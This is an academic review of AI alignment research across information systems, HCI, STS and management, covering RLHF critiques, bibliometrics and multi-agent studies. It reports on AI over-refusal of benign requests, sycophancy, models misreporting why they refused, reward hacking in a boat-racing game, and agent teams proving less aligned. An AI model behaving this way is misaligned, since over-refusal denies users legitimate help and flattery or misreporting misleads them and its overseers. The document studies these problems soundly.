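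Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues argued in a 2024 preprint, *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, that the criteria of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty conflict with one another and that RLHF can't ensure them. They published a revised version, *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, in a journal in 2025. The seven researchers work at Swedish and Dutch universities and include computer scientists, a philosopher and Roel Dobbe, who had earlier argued in "Hard Choices" that value alignment can't settle political disagreements. They accept that RLHF has improved language models but object that developers rely on it for safety while leaving the criteria undefined. In one influential study from 2022, for example, Anthropic's researchers mostly let paid raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

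Askell and colleagues define a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt to do what the user asks, as long as this isn't harmful. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that developers often reduce helpfulness to following the request as stated, although it can also mean questioning the request. For example, a recruiter who asks for the applicants most like last year's hires might benefit more from a warning about that criterion than from a list.

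They also connect helpfulness with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. In one experiment, models became much worse at simple arithmetic when the user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446. RLHF can encourage sycophancy because raters sometimes prefer an answer that matches their views to a correct one. If they do so 60 percent of the time, a reward model like InstructGPT's should score the flattering answer about 0.4 points higher, since σ(0.4) ≈ 0.6. Training will then push the language model toward flattery.

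The technical reply is that sycophancy is a measurable fault, and that developers can change what raters see. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which raters learn the likely consequences of an answer before they judge it. A recruiter might like a flattering account of a shortlist, but not after seeing a simulation in which the candidates perform badly. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues themselves cite this method with approval. Its success depends on how realistic the simulation is, and realism is hardest to ensure when the consequences are social or take years to appear.

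They also object to helpfulness on grounds of tone. A model that writes "I'm sorry" may lead users to believe that it has feelings, and friendly, humanlike answers are part of what makes a chatbot pleasant to use. This problem comes less from RLHF itself than from how developers use it, because they could reward impersonal answers instead. Their reasons for not doing so are probably commercial, which supports Lazar's point about incentives.

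Honesty requires a model to give accurate information and to be calibrated, so that answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues doubt that RLHF can achieve either. They argue that a reward model saves people from checking every answer, so people have fewer chances to notice a false one. They also argue that language models can't observe their own workings. A model may write "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in the context, and its explanation for refusing a request may have nothing to do with what caused the refusal.

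Calibration doesn't require a model to observe itself. If a model assigns 80 percent confidence to each of its judgments of 1,000 applicants and 800 prove correct, it is calibrated, however it reached them. Developers can test this and train for it. But the average may conceal large differences, for example if the model is much less accurate about people changing careers than about other applicants. The 80 percent figure, though correct overall, would then mislead a recruiter considering a career changer, so even this technical test depends on knowing who will use the model and whom they will assess.

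The objection about explanations is harder to answer. A rater can't tell whether a plausible explanation is true, so RLHF may simply reward the model for being convincing. Safety researchers have responded with interpretability research, which examines a model's internal mechanisms directly, and *Mind the Gap!* lists it among the field's key interventions. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues go further and state that language models can't reason. Later models have made that claim very hard to defend, but the objection doesn't depend on it, since a system could reason well and still misreport why it did something.

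Harmlessness means that a model should not be offensive or discriminatory. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a language model replaces some of the human raters and judges which of two answers is less harmful. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that the less harmful answer may still be harmful. This is one of their weaker points, because training uses comparisons to move the model toward less harmful answers, not to certify the preferred answer as safe. If one answer does 5 units of harm and another does 4, training favors the second, and later comparisons can favor answers that do 2 units or none.

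They are more convincing about refusals. A model can often avoid harm by refusing to answer, but some models have refused to tell a story about a trans person or to explain how to "kill a Linux process", which only means stopping a program. Refusing to mention a minority may itself reinforce prejudice against it. Developers can fix particular mistakes by adding examples, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept in return for an answer.

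Comparison also works badly when harm depends on where people use the answer. A summary that points out a gap in someone's employment could help them improve their résumé, but it could also keep them from getting an interview if a hiring company's software showed it to a recruiter. Raters see only the text, so they can't distinguish the two cases. They also have a reason to give the ratings they expect their employers to want, and most of those employers are American or at least Western, so hiring raters from more countries wouldn't be enough to make the ratings represent more cultures.

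The critics' alternative comes from system safety, an engineering discipline that studies accidents in systems controlled by software. Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers, described a "curse of flexibility" in which software can do so many things that nobody understands what it should do, or even what it shouldn't. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want developers to assess a system's outcomes in its setting, not just the text it produces. They also want the field to replace very large general-purpose models with smaller ones built for limited purposes, which would make it easier to say what a model is for. But the hiring model is already small and limited in purpose, and its developers still gave it the wrong objective.

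Their conclusion became milder between the two versions. In the 2024 preprint, they called value alignment "an impossible task" from a purely technical standpoint. In the journal version, they call it "misconceived" if people treat it as mostly technical, and they give RLHF a role alongside the design of institutions and decision-making processes. A technical researcher could accept the second claim without giving up any current work. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety has since broadened in response to such criticism and now includes research on technical governance and system safety.

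### Three supposed misconceptions

A 2024 article in the journal *AI and Ethics* treats much of the alignment problem as a mistake. It responds to an open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, asked companies to stop developing systems as powerful as GPT-4 for six months. Stuart Russell was among the letter's supporters. The article draws on Karl Marx and on Langdon Winner, a political theorist who studied the belief that technology develops independently of human choices. It attributes three misconceptions to the letter:

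| Misconception | Why people hold it | What the article proposes instead |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts of its own volition | People imagine a will in machines they don't understand, as they did with factory machinery and early personal computers | People direct AI toward their own purposes |
| AI development is out of control | Change comes quickly and has effects that few people expected | A powerful minority chooses its direction and speed |
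| Better algorithms and ethical principles can solve the problem | Public debate treats it as a matter for computer scientists and philosophers | The problem is political, so citizens need a say |

The first criticism applies to some popular writing about AI, but the technical problem doesn't depend on machines having a will. A machine can do exactly what people built it to do and still produce a result nobody wanted. The system that circled around targets in a boat-racing game was collecting the points its designers had rewarded, and Norbert Wiener's hypothetical bottle factory could bankrupt its owner without being conscious.

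The second criticism is better supported. The article describes national AI strategies, American restrictions on exporting chips to China, and Neom, a huge construction project in Saudi Arabia that depends on AI and is chaired by the crown prince. In each case, identifiable people speed up AI development or hold it back. But a company can control whether it builds a system without being able to predict what the system will do, and the article notes that the engineers who build language models don't fully understand them.

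Deliberate choices can also lead to a result that none of the people making them wanted. Suppose two AI companies each gain 3 if both take time to test their models and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up with 2 instead of 3. Each controls its own decision, but neither can secure the better result alone. This is still a political problem, as the article maintains, because a law or an enforceable agreement could change the payoffs. Supporters of a coordinated pause had a similar problem in mind.

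The article's best example for the third criticism is from San Francisco, where citizens protested in 2022 against armed police robots and stopped the city from using them. Nobody had to align the robots, because people could reject them. Alignment researchers often assume that someone will build the system, so they say little about the option of rejecting it. But a city that decided to use robots only if they never injured anyone would need engineers who could make them meet that condition.

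### The Stanford workshop

The workshop where Ahmed spoke, held on November 16 and 17, 2023, was an attempt to bring safety researchers together with people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. The most useful exchange was about a technical argument for a sociotechnical conclusion.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had earlier compared reward functions to contracts, presented a proof he had developed with Simon Zhuang that, under fairly mild assumptions, a system that optimizes only some of the things a person cares about will eventually make that person arbitrarily worse off. At Stanford, he pointed out that the mathematics also holds if the system neglects what another person cares about.

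Suppose a hiring system affects managers, recruiters and applicants, who each start with 4 points, and limited resources keep the total at 12. A system that counts only managers and recruiters can raise their combined score from 8 to 10 by taking 2 points from the applicants. It can raise the score to 16 by leaving the applicants with −4, and its objective doesn't limit how much further it can go. The applicants end up worse off than before, rather than only missing out on the benefits. Members of the audience objected that the things people care about may not be independent. If fair treatment attracted better applicants, for example, managers would gain too, and the system might have a reason to protect applicants.

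Two other presentations tested whether developers could let more people choose a model's values:

- Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind presented STELA, which replaces isolated raters with focus groups. Participants from four marginalized groups in the United States discussed a model's answers, researchers turned the discussions into rules, and experts reviewed the rules. These differed in important ways from rules that developers had written, and participants reported that the process helped them feel empowered.
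- Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on rules for a model and could propose new ones, and the researchers kept those with enough support. A model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test.

The second project gives some support to the technical reply to Lazar and Nelson, because it used an existing training method to implement rules that a sample of the public had chosen. But the difference in behavior was small, and keeping only popular rules may favor the majority. The audience also asked whether a private company should run a democratic process at all. In STELA, researchers rather than participants wrote the final rules, and some people thought advocacy groups should have been involved.

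Participants widely agreed that RLHF has limits. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI listed several of its assumptions, including that people's preferences stay the same over time and that developers can combine them across people by adding up scores. Companies rarely publish their reward models, so outsiders can't easily check how much these assumptions matter. Ahmed suggested that researchers on fairness and accountability could learn from the safety community's success in building a field.

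Valenzuela and Harding recorded general support for involving more people, but less agreement on whom to include. Current users are an obvious choice, but a technology can affect people who don't yet have access to it, and long consultations can delay help for those it is already harming. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) later examined whether the two sides belong to the same field. They consider the simple view that research counts as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This view would include research on discriminatory hiring software, but they find that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organizations often describe their work.

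### STS scholars and their neighbors

Ahmed and colleagues' study is the closest of these works to STS in method, because they observe how a group produces knowledge and gains influence. Lazar is a philosopher, and Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues rely on safety engineering at least as much as on the social study of science. Researchers in STS and nearby social sciences have been more interested in what alignment does to society than in whether it works.

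Schwerzmann and Campolo (2025), in *Desired behaviors*, describe alignment as a new ethics that connects two kinds of norm. An "is" norm comes from statistical patterns in data, such as the rate at which past recruiters hired each group. An "ought" norm is a value that developers introduce to steer a model away from undesired behavior, such as a requirement to recommend both groups equally often. They argue that this approach turns ethics into a problem of control, and so weakens people's ability to make political decisions about how to live with AI. A developer could answer that stating an "ought" explicitly gives people something to dispute, as it did for the encyclopedia editors who wrote their own standard for a language model. That answer works only where people outside the company can see and change the standard.

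In *Autocompleting inequality*, Zajko analyzes chatbot training as a form of social ordering. A language model first learns cultural attitudes from its data. Developers then redirect these attitudes toward what they consider safe, and some users try to get around the restrictions. Engineers usually call these attempts attacks on the model, but in Zajko's account they can also be disputes over whose social order the model should uphold.

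Some technical researchers agree that the hard part is political. *What ought AI do?* discusses Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks the difficulty lies in deciding what a model ought to do, not in the modeling. He is more optimistic about the technical side than most alignment researchers. Jan Leike, for example, expected RLHF to fail once people could no longer judge which of two answers was better.

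STS scholars have also begun to study where safety research is heading. *Mapping public values in AI safety research*, a conference paper by O'Donovan, Stilgoe and colleagues, combines publication data with qualitative analysis to find out which public values this research expresses and how it describes society's needs. It cites both Ahmed and colleagues and Lazar and Nelson. This approach could show whether safety researchers concentrate on problems that matter to the public, which a study of forums or a criticism of RLHF cannot do.

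Recent articles in two leading STS journals approach AI through concepts other than alignment. In *Social Studies of Science*, *Attending to 'Computational Universalism'* (2026) contributes to a debate about computing's claims to universality. In *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, *More-than-Human Mediation* (2025) considers what social scientists can contribute to building AI, beyond ethical guidelines and criticism from outside. It is about environmental AI systems, but Irving and Askell raised much the same question about alignment in 2019.

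## How often the fields use the term and whom they cite

Scholars in all four fields now write about AI alignment, but individual works don't show how common such research is or whether scholars in each field read the others' work. Counts of words, co-authors and references give a rough idea of both. These counts are harder to interpret than they look, partly because "alignment" already had other meanings.

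### Counting a word with several meanings

The Association for Information Systems, the main professional body for IS scholars, runs an online library of journal articles and conference papers. Its *Content Posted in 2025* lists that year's additions alphabetically. The first 300 or so titles, which go only as far as "A Pr", include three English titles and one Portuguese title that use the word "alignment". None of the four is about AI alignment. One English title and the Portuguese one, which is on cloud computing, use the word in its older IS sense of business-IT alignment. Another is about agreement among the people involved in a company's digital transformation, and the fourth is about matching university courses to the needs of Taiwan's AI industry.

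This is only part of the list, and three or four titles are too few to estimate shares for the whole library. Even if half of all "alignment" titles were about AI alignment, three titles picked at random would have a one-in-eight chance (0.5³ = 0.125) of including none. But titles beginning with "AI alignment" or "Aligning AI" would appear in this part of the alphabet, and there aren't any. The library also adds older papers, so the list doesn't show what IS scholars wrote in 2025.

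Searching for "artificial intelligence" together with "alignment" would still return papers about business strategy. Ikart (2026), in *Strategic Alignment of Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with Business Strategy and Value Creation*, reviewed 79 studies chosen from an initial 1,688 publications. The title contains both terms and the review takes an IS perspective, but it is about how AI helps companies compete. Ikart builds on Henderson and Venkatraman's model and uses "misalignment" to mean a poor fit between a company's AI projects and its strategic priorities. The review covers bias as one of several ethical concerns that complicate adoption.

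Such false matches distort trends as well as totals. Suppose IS journals publish 100 articles in one year that contain both terms, and 5 of them are about AI alignment. A few years later they publish 200, and 25 are about AI alignment. The raw count has doubled, but the number of articles about AI alignment has grown fivefold. Someone has to read at least the abstracts to tell which articles are relevant. Benbya and colleagues, for example, discarded about half of the articles that their search of MIS Quarterly found. Searching for "human values" can also produce false matches. One of the 25 articles that Han and Nikou read in full was about the meanings of "value" in connection with the Internet of Things.

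The *Keyword* index of the Journal of Management Information Systems is a more precise source. An undated copy lists one article under "AI alignment", the 2024 study of trust by Saffarizadeh and colleagues. So the term had reached a leading IS journal by 2024, but one article can't show a trend. The index would also miss any article on misspecified objectives that used other keywords.

### Counts of AI safety research

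Bibliometric studies, which count and map publications, cover many more works. Most of them are about AI safety, which is broader than alignment.

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications from 1985 to 2019 in Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. They searched for eleven topics, including value alignment, reward hacking, explainability, fairness and AI ethics, and adjusted each search until about 90 percent of a sample of the results was relevant. Research had increased significantly since 2015, mostly because of work on explaining what AI systems do. Value alignment was a low-volume topic, but it was growing strongly. Juric and colleagues still considered it the most important topic in the long term, a judgment that the counts neither support nor weaken. They reasoned that a machine with the same goals as people has no incentive to harm them, while other safeguards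 may fail against a machine more capable than people.

Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, continued past 2022. They searched Scopus for publications with "AI safety" or "safe AI" in the title, abstract or keywords, and analyzed 608 of them:

| Year | Publications |
|---|---|
| 1995 to 2019 | 74 |
| 2020 | 38 |
| 2021 | 47 |
| 2022 | 45 |
| 2023 | 86 |
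| 2024 | 198 |
| 2025, to June | 120 |

The yearly number of publications hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, then nearly doubled in 2023 and more than doubled in 2024. About two-thirds of the publications date from 2023 or later. ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 may have drawn researchers to the subject, but yearly counts can't separate its effect from that of other events, such as the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Azmi and colleagues describe the 608 publications as the most cited ones. If so, the sample may leave out recent papers that had not had time to collect citations, and the real growth may have been steeper.

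The two studies' estimates of the field's size differ greatly, mainly because they searched for different things. Azmi and colleagues count 74 publications up to the end of 2019, whereas Juric and colleagues found 3,052 with the keyword "machine learning" alone. In the Juric results, *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most articles on technical safety, with 249, and common keywords included "fuzzy systems" and "genetic algorithms". Much of this work was probably about making ordinary software easier to understand, not about misspecified objectives. The search by Azmi and colleagues, by contrast, was too narrow, since it would miss a paper on RLHF that mentioned "alignment" but never "AI safety".

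Both studies also miss research that never reaches an academic publisher. Juric and colleagues noted that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only on blogs or as preprints, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, had decided not to publish most of its research. The later study's ranking of institutions therefore reflects academic publishing more than it reflects who does the research. The University of Louisville and Oxford tie for first with 25 publications each, Google and DeepMind have seven each, and OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top 20.

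The later study allows a rough comparison of disciplines. Of its 608 publications, 455 were in computer science, 77 in social sciences and 24 in business, management and accounting. Scopus assigns these subject areas by journal or conference, and a publication can belong to several. Azmi and colleagues give the business figure as 2.13 percent, which is its share of all subject labels. As a share of the 608 publications, it is about 4 percent. IS, HCI and STS have no subject areas of their own at this level.

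None of the 17 outlets that published more than three of these works is a leading IS, management or STS journal, and CHI is not among them. The closest to these fields is *AI & Society*, which published ten. Researchers in the four disciplines therefore seldom contributed to the literature that uses the phrase "AI safety", at least in these outlets. They may still have written about alignment using other terms.

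Azmi and colleagues also report that computer scientists wrote less than 7 percent of their co-authored papers with scholars of ethics or law, and that less than 10 percent of citations were between technical research and governance research. These figures are hard to check because their account of the method doesn't explain how they assigned authors to disciplines or mapped citations.

Neither study gives yearly figures for IS, HCI, management or STS, or counts the word "alignment" both before and after 2022. The closest figure for IS comes from *Exploring semantic relationships and cross-disciplinary influences* (Shukla, Terziyan and Tiihonen, 2025), which examined ten IS journals. It found that the number of articles about AI or machine learning rose by nearly nine a year over about a decade, with most of the growth after 2019. IS scholars' interest in AI was therefore growing before ChatGPT,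 but this doesn't show when they became interested in alignment.

### Who writes with whom

Another way to measure separation is to look at who works together. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller did this for AI safety and AI ethics, rather than for whole disciplines, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They used "AI ethics" to mean research on fairness, accountability, transparency and present harms.

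They started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences. Four of these cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialize in AI ethics, fairness or security. Roytburg and Miller then selected and labeled papers in three steps:

1. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a test on 225 papers that they had labeled by hand, this found 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers. It also produced many false matches, with false-positive rates of 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics.
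2. A language model read the title and abstract of each remaining paper and decided whether safety or ethics was its main topic. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. For a sample of these decisions, two human annotators agreed closely with each other and with the model. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, were above 0.9, where 1 is perfect agreement.
3. They gave each paper a score according to the keywords it matched:

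score = safety keywords / (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

A paper with a score of 1 is "pure" safety, one with a score of 0 is "pure" ethics, and the rest are mixed. A paper on hiring software that matched "goal misalignment", "algorithmic bias" and "gender bias" would score 1/3 and count as mixed. The sample had 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones (9.5 percent). These counts depend somewhat on the keyword lists. "Interpretability" is a safety keyword and "transparency" an ethics keyword, although both can refer to understanding how a model works. "Value-sensitive design", which comes from HCI, counts as ethics.

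Roytburg and Miller next built a network of the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of the papers, with a link between any two who had written one together. Homophily is the share of links that join authors of the same group. Suppose there are 100 links, of which 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 join one of each. Homophily is then

(47 + 36) / 100 = 83 percent

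For safety researchers the share is 47/(47 + 17), or 73 percent, and for ethics researchers it is 36/(36 + 17), or 68 percent. Both are lower than the overall figure because the 17 mixed links count against each group, but only once in the whole network. This example closely matches Roytburg and Miller's findings of 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics.

If two groups of equal size chose their co-authors at random, about half of the links would stay within a group. The observed figure is much higher, and Roytburg and Miller also found it significantly higher than in networks where they shuffled the labels or rearranged the links. When they removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose to 90.7 percent, so well-connected people accounted for many of the links between the groups.

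Part of the homophily comes from the method. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, so two people who always publish together will have the same label, whatever their backgrounds. Shuffling the labels removes this similarity from the comparison figure but not from the observed one. A stricter test would label each author in a pair using only the papers written without the other.

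It is also unclear which authors the 83.1 percent describes. Roytburg and Miller scored authors by combining the scores of their papers, so a pure safety author has written only pure safety papers and can't have written one with a pure ethics author, because that paper would need to score both 1 and 0. Yet about 17 percent of the links cross between the groups. Mixed authors made up 51 percent of the network, and the calculation probably assigned each to the nearer side. If so, the figure describes people who lean toward safety or ethics, although the paper calls them "exclusively focused" on one.

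The study's other main finding is that a few people connect the two groups. If a safety researcher has written with Ana, and Ana has written with an ethics researcher, then Ana is on the shortest path between them. The paper's abstract states that 5 percent of papers are responsible for more than 85 percent of such bridging connections. The detailed results give this as a finding about authors:

| | Top 1 percent of authors | Top 5 percent of authors |
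|---|---|---|
| Share of safety-ethics shortest paths they are on | 58.0% | 88.1% |
| The same, with labels shuffled | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| The same, with links rearranged | 38.3% | 77.0% |

The difference between the first two rows is statistically significant but small. A few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in this network, even groups chosen at random. The concentration is real, but it mostly reflects how AI researchers collaborate in general. The same applies to the bridges' fragility. After Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of paths through the top 1 percent fell to zero, as it did in both comparisons.

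The distances between authors also indicate a moderate separation. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. But the share was even lower among pairs of ethics researchers, at 15.0 percent, while it was 23.6 percent among pairs of safety researchers. Within seven steps, pairs from different groups were almost as likely to be connected as pairs from the same group, and the difference was no longer significant.

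Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship rather than citation because they considered it a more direct sign of collaboration, but they acknowledged that it doesn't capture influence through reading. A management scholar who read and cited every paper on RLHF would not appear in the network without publishing at one of the twelve conferences. The study also excludes journals, where IS, management research and STS mainly publish, and its conferences don't include CHI. The 83.1 percent figure therefore doesn't measure the distance between machine learning and any of the four disciplines.

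### Whom the papers cite

Reference lists come closer to showing what scholars have read. The lists of three papers from IS and management differ considerably, but the papers were hand-picked, so they can't show what is typical of either field.

| Type of work cited | Han and Nikou (2021) | Grote and colleagues (2026) | Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML safety | none | an article on extreme AI risks | work on RLHF, InstructGPT and language assistants, and several surveys |
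| General books and philosophy on alignment | five works, including Russell and Gabriel | none | Gabriel |
| AI ethics | one article | about a dozen works, mostly on accountability | work on the harms of language models and on documenting them |
| Home discipline | 17 of 24 entries | most of about 140 entries | agency theory and guides to reviewing IS literature |

Han and Nikou learned about alignment mainly from books and philosophy. They cite Russell's *Human Compatible*, Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem*, Gabriel's article on values, an essay by Yudkowsky on the complexity of human values, and an article by Margit Sutrop on the challenges of aligning AI with human values. They cite no technical research on training a system to follow people's preferences, although such work had been available since 2017. This fits their aim of persuading IS scholars to study human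 values, but their readers would learn about the problem without learning what machine-learning researchers had tried.

The reference list in Grote and colleagues' article is much longer and draws mostly on management, psychology and research on how people operate complex technology. The entry closest to the ML safety literature is a 2024 article in *Science* by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio on managing extreme AI risks. The list includes nothing on RLHF or misspecified objectives. When Grote and colleagues mention how hard it is to add safeguards to language models, they cite a paper on interface design. They also cite a newspaper report about a researcher who left OpenAI and accused it of neglecting safety, but they cite no technical safety research.

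Grote and colleagues were writing about accountability and didn't need to explain how RLHF works, but their theory depends partly on how much control developers have over a complex system, and much of the missing literature is about that control. They draw on AI ethics, including three papers from FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They also cite an STS article by Madeleine Elish on how the human operators of automated systems end up taking the blame for failures. This one management article drew more on AI ethics and STS than on ML safety.

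Kaltenpoth and Müller show that a business-school paper can use the technical literature extensively. They cite Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work on learning from human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues on InstructGPT, and Askell and colleagues on helpful, honest and harmless models. They also cite the paper that introduced direct preference optimization, the training method that Foster and Rawski used, and classics of agency theory by Eisenhardt and by Jensen and Meckling. Their subject probably explains the difference, since they were advising companies on how to select and train language models and could hardly have done so without the technical research.

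Grote and colleagues' article is the latest of the three papers and cites the least on alignment itself, so the difference between the 2021 paper and the 2025 one is not clear evidence of progress. The three papers also do not represent HCI or STS. Some critics who borrow from STS, such as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, necessarily cite the technical work they dispute.

### Influence in the other direction

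There is less evidence on whether alignment researchers cite the four disciplines. Kaltenpoth and Müller summarize several technical surveys of alignment. One organizes the subject around robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. Another uses outer alignment, inner alignment and interpretability, and a third uses data, training and evaluation. None of these headings is about organizations, and Kaltenpoth and Müller complain that existing research doesn't consider how companies adopt AI. The headings only show what each survey covers, though, and a chapter on ethicality, for instance, could cite a lot of social science.

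At least one publication cites IS research. Juric and colleagues, who worked in a faculty of electrical engineering and computing, list eight general surveys of AI safety, one of which appeared in the *International Journal of Information Management*, an IS journal. That survey covers the challenges and opportunities of AI from the perspective of many disciplines, so it is much broader than most of the others.

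Shukla and colleagues studied influence between AI and IS on a larger scale. IS scholars have long claimed that their field guides AI research by clarifying its questions, and Shukla and colleagues wanted to test this with publication data. They first measured how often papers in each field mention the other. In Scopus, over ten years, they found:

- 189,461 IS papers, of which 20.7 percent mentioned AI or machine learning
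- 902,849 AI papers, of which 13.6 percent mentioned information systems

In 2024 alone, the shares were about 37 percent and 14 percent. Shukla and colleagues took such figures as a sign that IS depends more on AI than AI does on IS.

These percentages need a correction for the size of the two fields. There were almost five times as many AI papers as IS papers. If authors mentioned the other field purely in proportion to its size, IS papers would mention AI about 4.8 times as often as AI papers mention information systems. The actual ratio is

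20.7 / 13.6 ≈ 1.5

By this rough standard, AI papers mention information systems more often than expected. Shukla and colleagues describe a similar correction but did not apply it because the databases lacked the figures they needed. Using the number of papers in each field gives only an approximation. An AI paper may also mention an "information system" as a kind of software, without drawing on the discipline that studies it.

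The difference is clearer in citations. Shukla and colleagues took ten highly cited papers each from AI and information systems (IS) and checked which fields had cited them. One AI paper, on detecting objects in images, had 35,269 citations, about 12 percent of them from papers that Web of Science classifies as IS. Only about 3 percent of citations to the ten IS papers came from AI.

Web of Science's broad definition of information systems complicates this comparison. *IEEE Access*, a broad engineering journal, supplied 22 percent of the papers in the category. One of its most cited papers is on federated learning, a way to train a model on data stored in different places, and Shukla and colleagues also used that paper as an example of influential AI research. Many of the "IS" papers that cite AI research are therefore technical papers with little connection to the business-school discipline.

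Their comparison of journals partly avoids this problem, because the IS journals include the *European Journal of Information Systems* and the *Information Systems Journal*, which belong to that discipline. Articles about AI in IS journals increased by nearly nine a year, while articles related to IS in ten AI journals increased by only 2.6, even though the search of the AI journals also accepted general phrases such as "research methods". This supports the view that IS scholars have taken up AI faster than AI researchers have taken up IS. But an IS article that uses a neural network to predict sales counts the same in these figures as one about whose goals a system serves.

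## What the separation costs each side

The separation harms a field only if another field has knowledge that would improve its work, so low numbers of citations and joint papers between fields are not enough to prove harm. Researchers have good evidence of several problems that such knowledge might help with, but it is usually harder to show that the separation caused them or that reading more widely would solve them.

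### Intentions that form during use

*Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) argues that machine-learning researchers misjudge users' intentions. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. Researchers who train language models tend to treat a user's intention as hidden but stable, so that the system only has to discover it, but HCI researchers have found that people often form their intentions while they use a system. A recruiter who types "write an advertisement for a support job" may not have decided whether patience or technical knowledge matters more. If the AI immediately produces a polished advertisement, it makes that choice for the recruiter, who may not notice.

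The paper describes three kinds of harm. The AI may finish a task before the user knows what they want, its first suggestion may limit what they consider afterwards, or its answer may please them at first but serve them badly later. The proposed measure of this last harm, false satisfaction, is

max(s_T − s_(T+Δ), 0)

where s_T is the user's satisfaction when the conversation ends and s_(T+Δ) is their satisfaction some time later. If the recruiter rates the advertisement 8 out of 10 on the day and 5 after meeting the applicants, false satisfaction is 3. A rating collected during the conversation would record only the 8.

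Most of the evidence comes from earlier studies. People write vague prompts and, on larger tasks, struggle to say in advance what would count as success. Language models are often sycophantic and tend to give polished answers even to vague requests. Jo and colleagues also tried two methods that machine-learning researchers had designed to make models more collaborative. They wrote 11 prompts about writing, personal advice, mathematics and programming, and ran each with and without background information about the user. CollabLLM, which trains models to collaborate over a whole conversation, often finished too early. For example, it gave a mathematics student a full solution without addressing the step the student didn't understand. Star-Gate, which trains models to generate clarifying questions, often produced unhelpful ones, such as which aspects of the code a beginner found most interesting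 when the program had printed the wrong total.

This test is weak evidence because the researchers wrote the prompts, decided what an ideal answer would be and judged the results themselves, and no real users took part. One answer labeled as given without background information mentions the student's teacher, who appears only in that information, so the label may be wrong. The earlier studies do support the claim that people often lack settled intentions. Current alignment methods plausibly handle this badly, but the claim that a different kind of training would help is so far only asserted.

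The separation also hurts HCI, according to the same paper. HCI researchers have built tools that let people compare several drafts or edit a plan step by step, but each tool usually suits one kind of task, such as coding or brainstorming for fiction. They often evaluate these tools qualitatively on small samples, and developers treat the tools as additions to a finished model. Machine-learning researchers, by contrast, can retrain the general-purpose model itself. The criticism is fair, though it applies more to particular interfaces than to broader HCI frameworks such as Subramonyam and colleagues' alignment games.

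To combine the two approaches, Jo and colleagues propose training a model to recognize the kind of task, infer how far the user's thinking has progressed and offer help that suits that stage. The model would ask for more context whenever doing so lowers

E[M] + λC

where M is the cost of an unsuitable answer, C is the cost of asking, and λ is the weight that the developer gives to the user's impatience. Suppose an unsuitable advertisement costs the recruiter 10 minutes, and an immediate draft has a 40 percent chance of being unsuitable. The expected cost is 4. A question that takes one minute to answer lowers the chance to 10 percent, which makes the total 1 + λ, so the AI should ask if λ is below 3. Nobody yet knows what λ should be. A high value leaves users with hasty answers, while a low one may seem paternalistic to people who just want a draft.

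Disciplinary separation is only part of the explanation. Most AI products offer a single text box and a subscription that makes an extra prompt feel free, and according to the paper, both encourage hasty requests. Those are commercial choices that better knowledge of HCI might not change.

### Teams of AI agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied a problem closer to management research. Their group, most of whom work at Anthropic, is different from Hua Shen's. They compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model on 12 tasks.

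In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based each of these tasks on conduct that had led a US federal agency to take enforcement action. The agents worked as managers, specialists or interns and emailed one another. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, which reviewed one another's work. One program had to recommend the news articles that would get the most views, in a dataset where misinformation tended to get more views. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

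A language model graded the consultancy proposals for business value and for how well they followed Claude's constitution, the published principles Anthropic uses to train its models. The researchers scored the programs directly, either on views and misinformation or on costs and missed cases. They called the second score in each task "ethics", but used it to measure adherence to the developer's standard rather than ethics in general.

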